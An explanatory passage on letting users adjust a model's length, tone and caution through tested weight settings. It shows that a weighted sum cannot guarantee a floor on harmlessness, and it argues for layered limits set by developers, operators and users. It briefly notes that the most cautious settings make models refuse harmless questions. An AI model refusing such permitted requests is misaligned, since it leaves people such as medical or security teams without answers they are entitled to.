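Users know things that neither the prompt nor the preference data contains, such as how much detail they want today. A bad choice of length, tone, humour or level of detail mostly affects the reader, who can easily reverse it, so an automatic default with a visible override seems right for these qualities.

The control should use words or examples instead of bare numbers. "Brief", "standard" and "detailed" could each stand for a tested value of w, and sample answers would show what each one does. This also avoids offering settings that users couldn't tell apart.

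Users should arguably also have some control over caution, because the most cautious settings can make a model refuse harmless questions. A medical service or a security team may have good reason to want fuller answers than the general public gets.

#### Fixed limits on safety

Adjusting harmlessness differs from adjusting brevity because a harmful answer may hurt people who have no access to the setting. Any adjustable safety setting can be lowered, so the developer should judge the system by how it behaves at the lowest setting anyone can reach.

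A minimum trade-off weight does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In the running example, suppose a service requires harmlessness to have a weight of at least 0.3. At w = (0.7, 0.3), response A still has the highest total, 1.4 against 1.15 for B and 0.6 for C, even though its harmlessness score is 0. A weighted sum allows any loss of harmlessness if the gain in helpfulness is large enough. A fixed safety limit requires a separate check on the response itself that doesn't depend on w.

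The developer could reasonably set the limits, the organisation running the service could choose a default and a permitted range within them, and users could adjust the balance within that range. A hospital could then require more caution than is usual for a general assistant while still letting patients choose shorter or simpler explanations. The limits should also apply to settings chosen automatically, because the wording of a prompt can change those settings. When deciding whether to release the model's parameters, the developer should assume that people who run their own copy can use every setting, because limits enforced by a service won't bind them.
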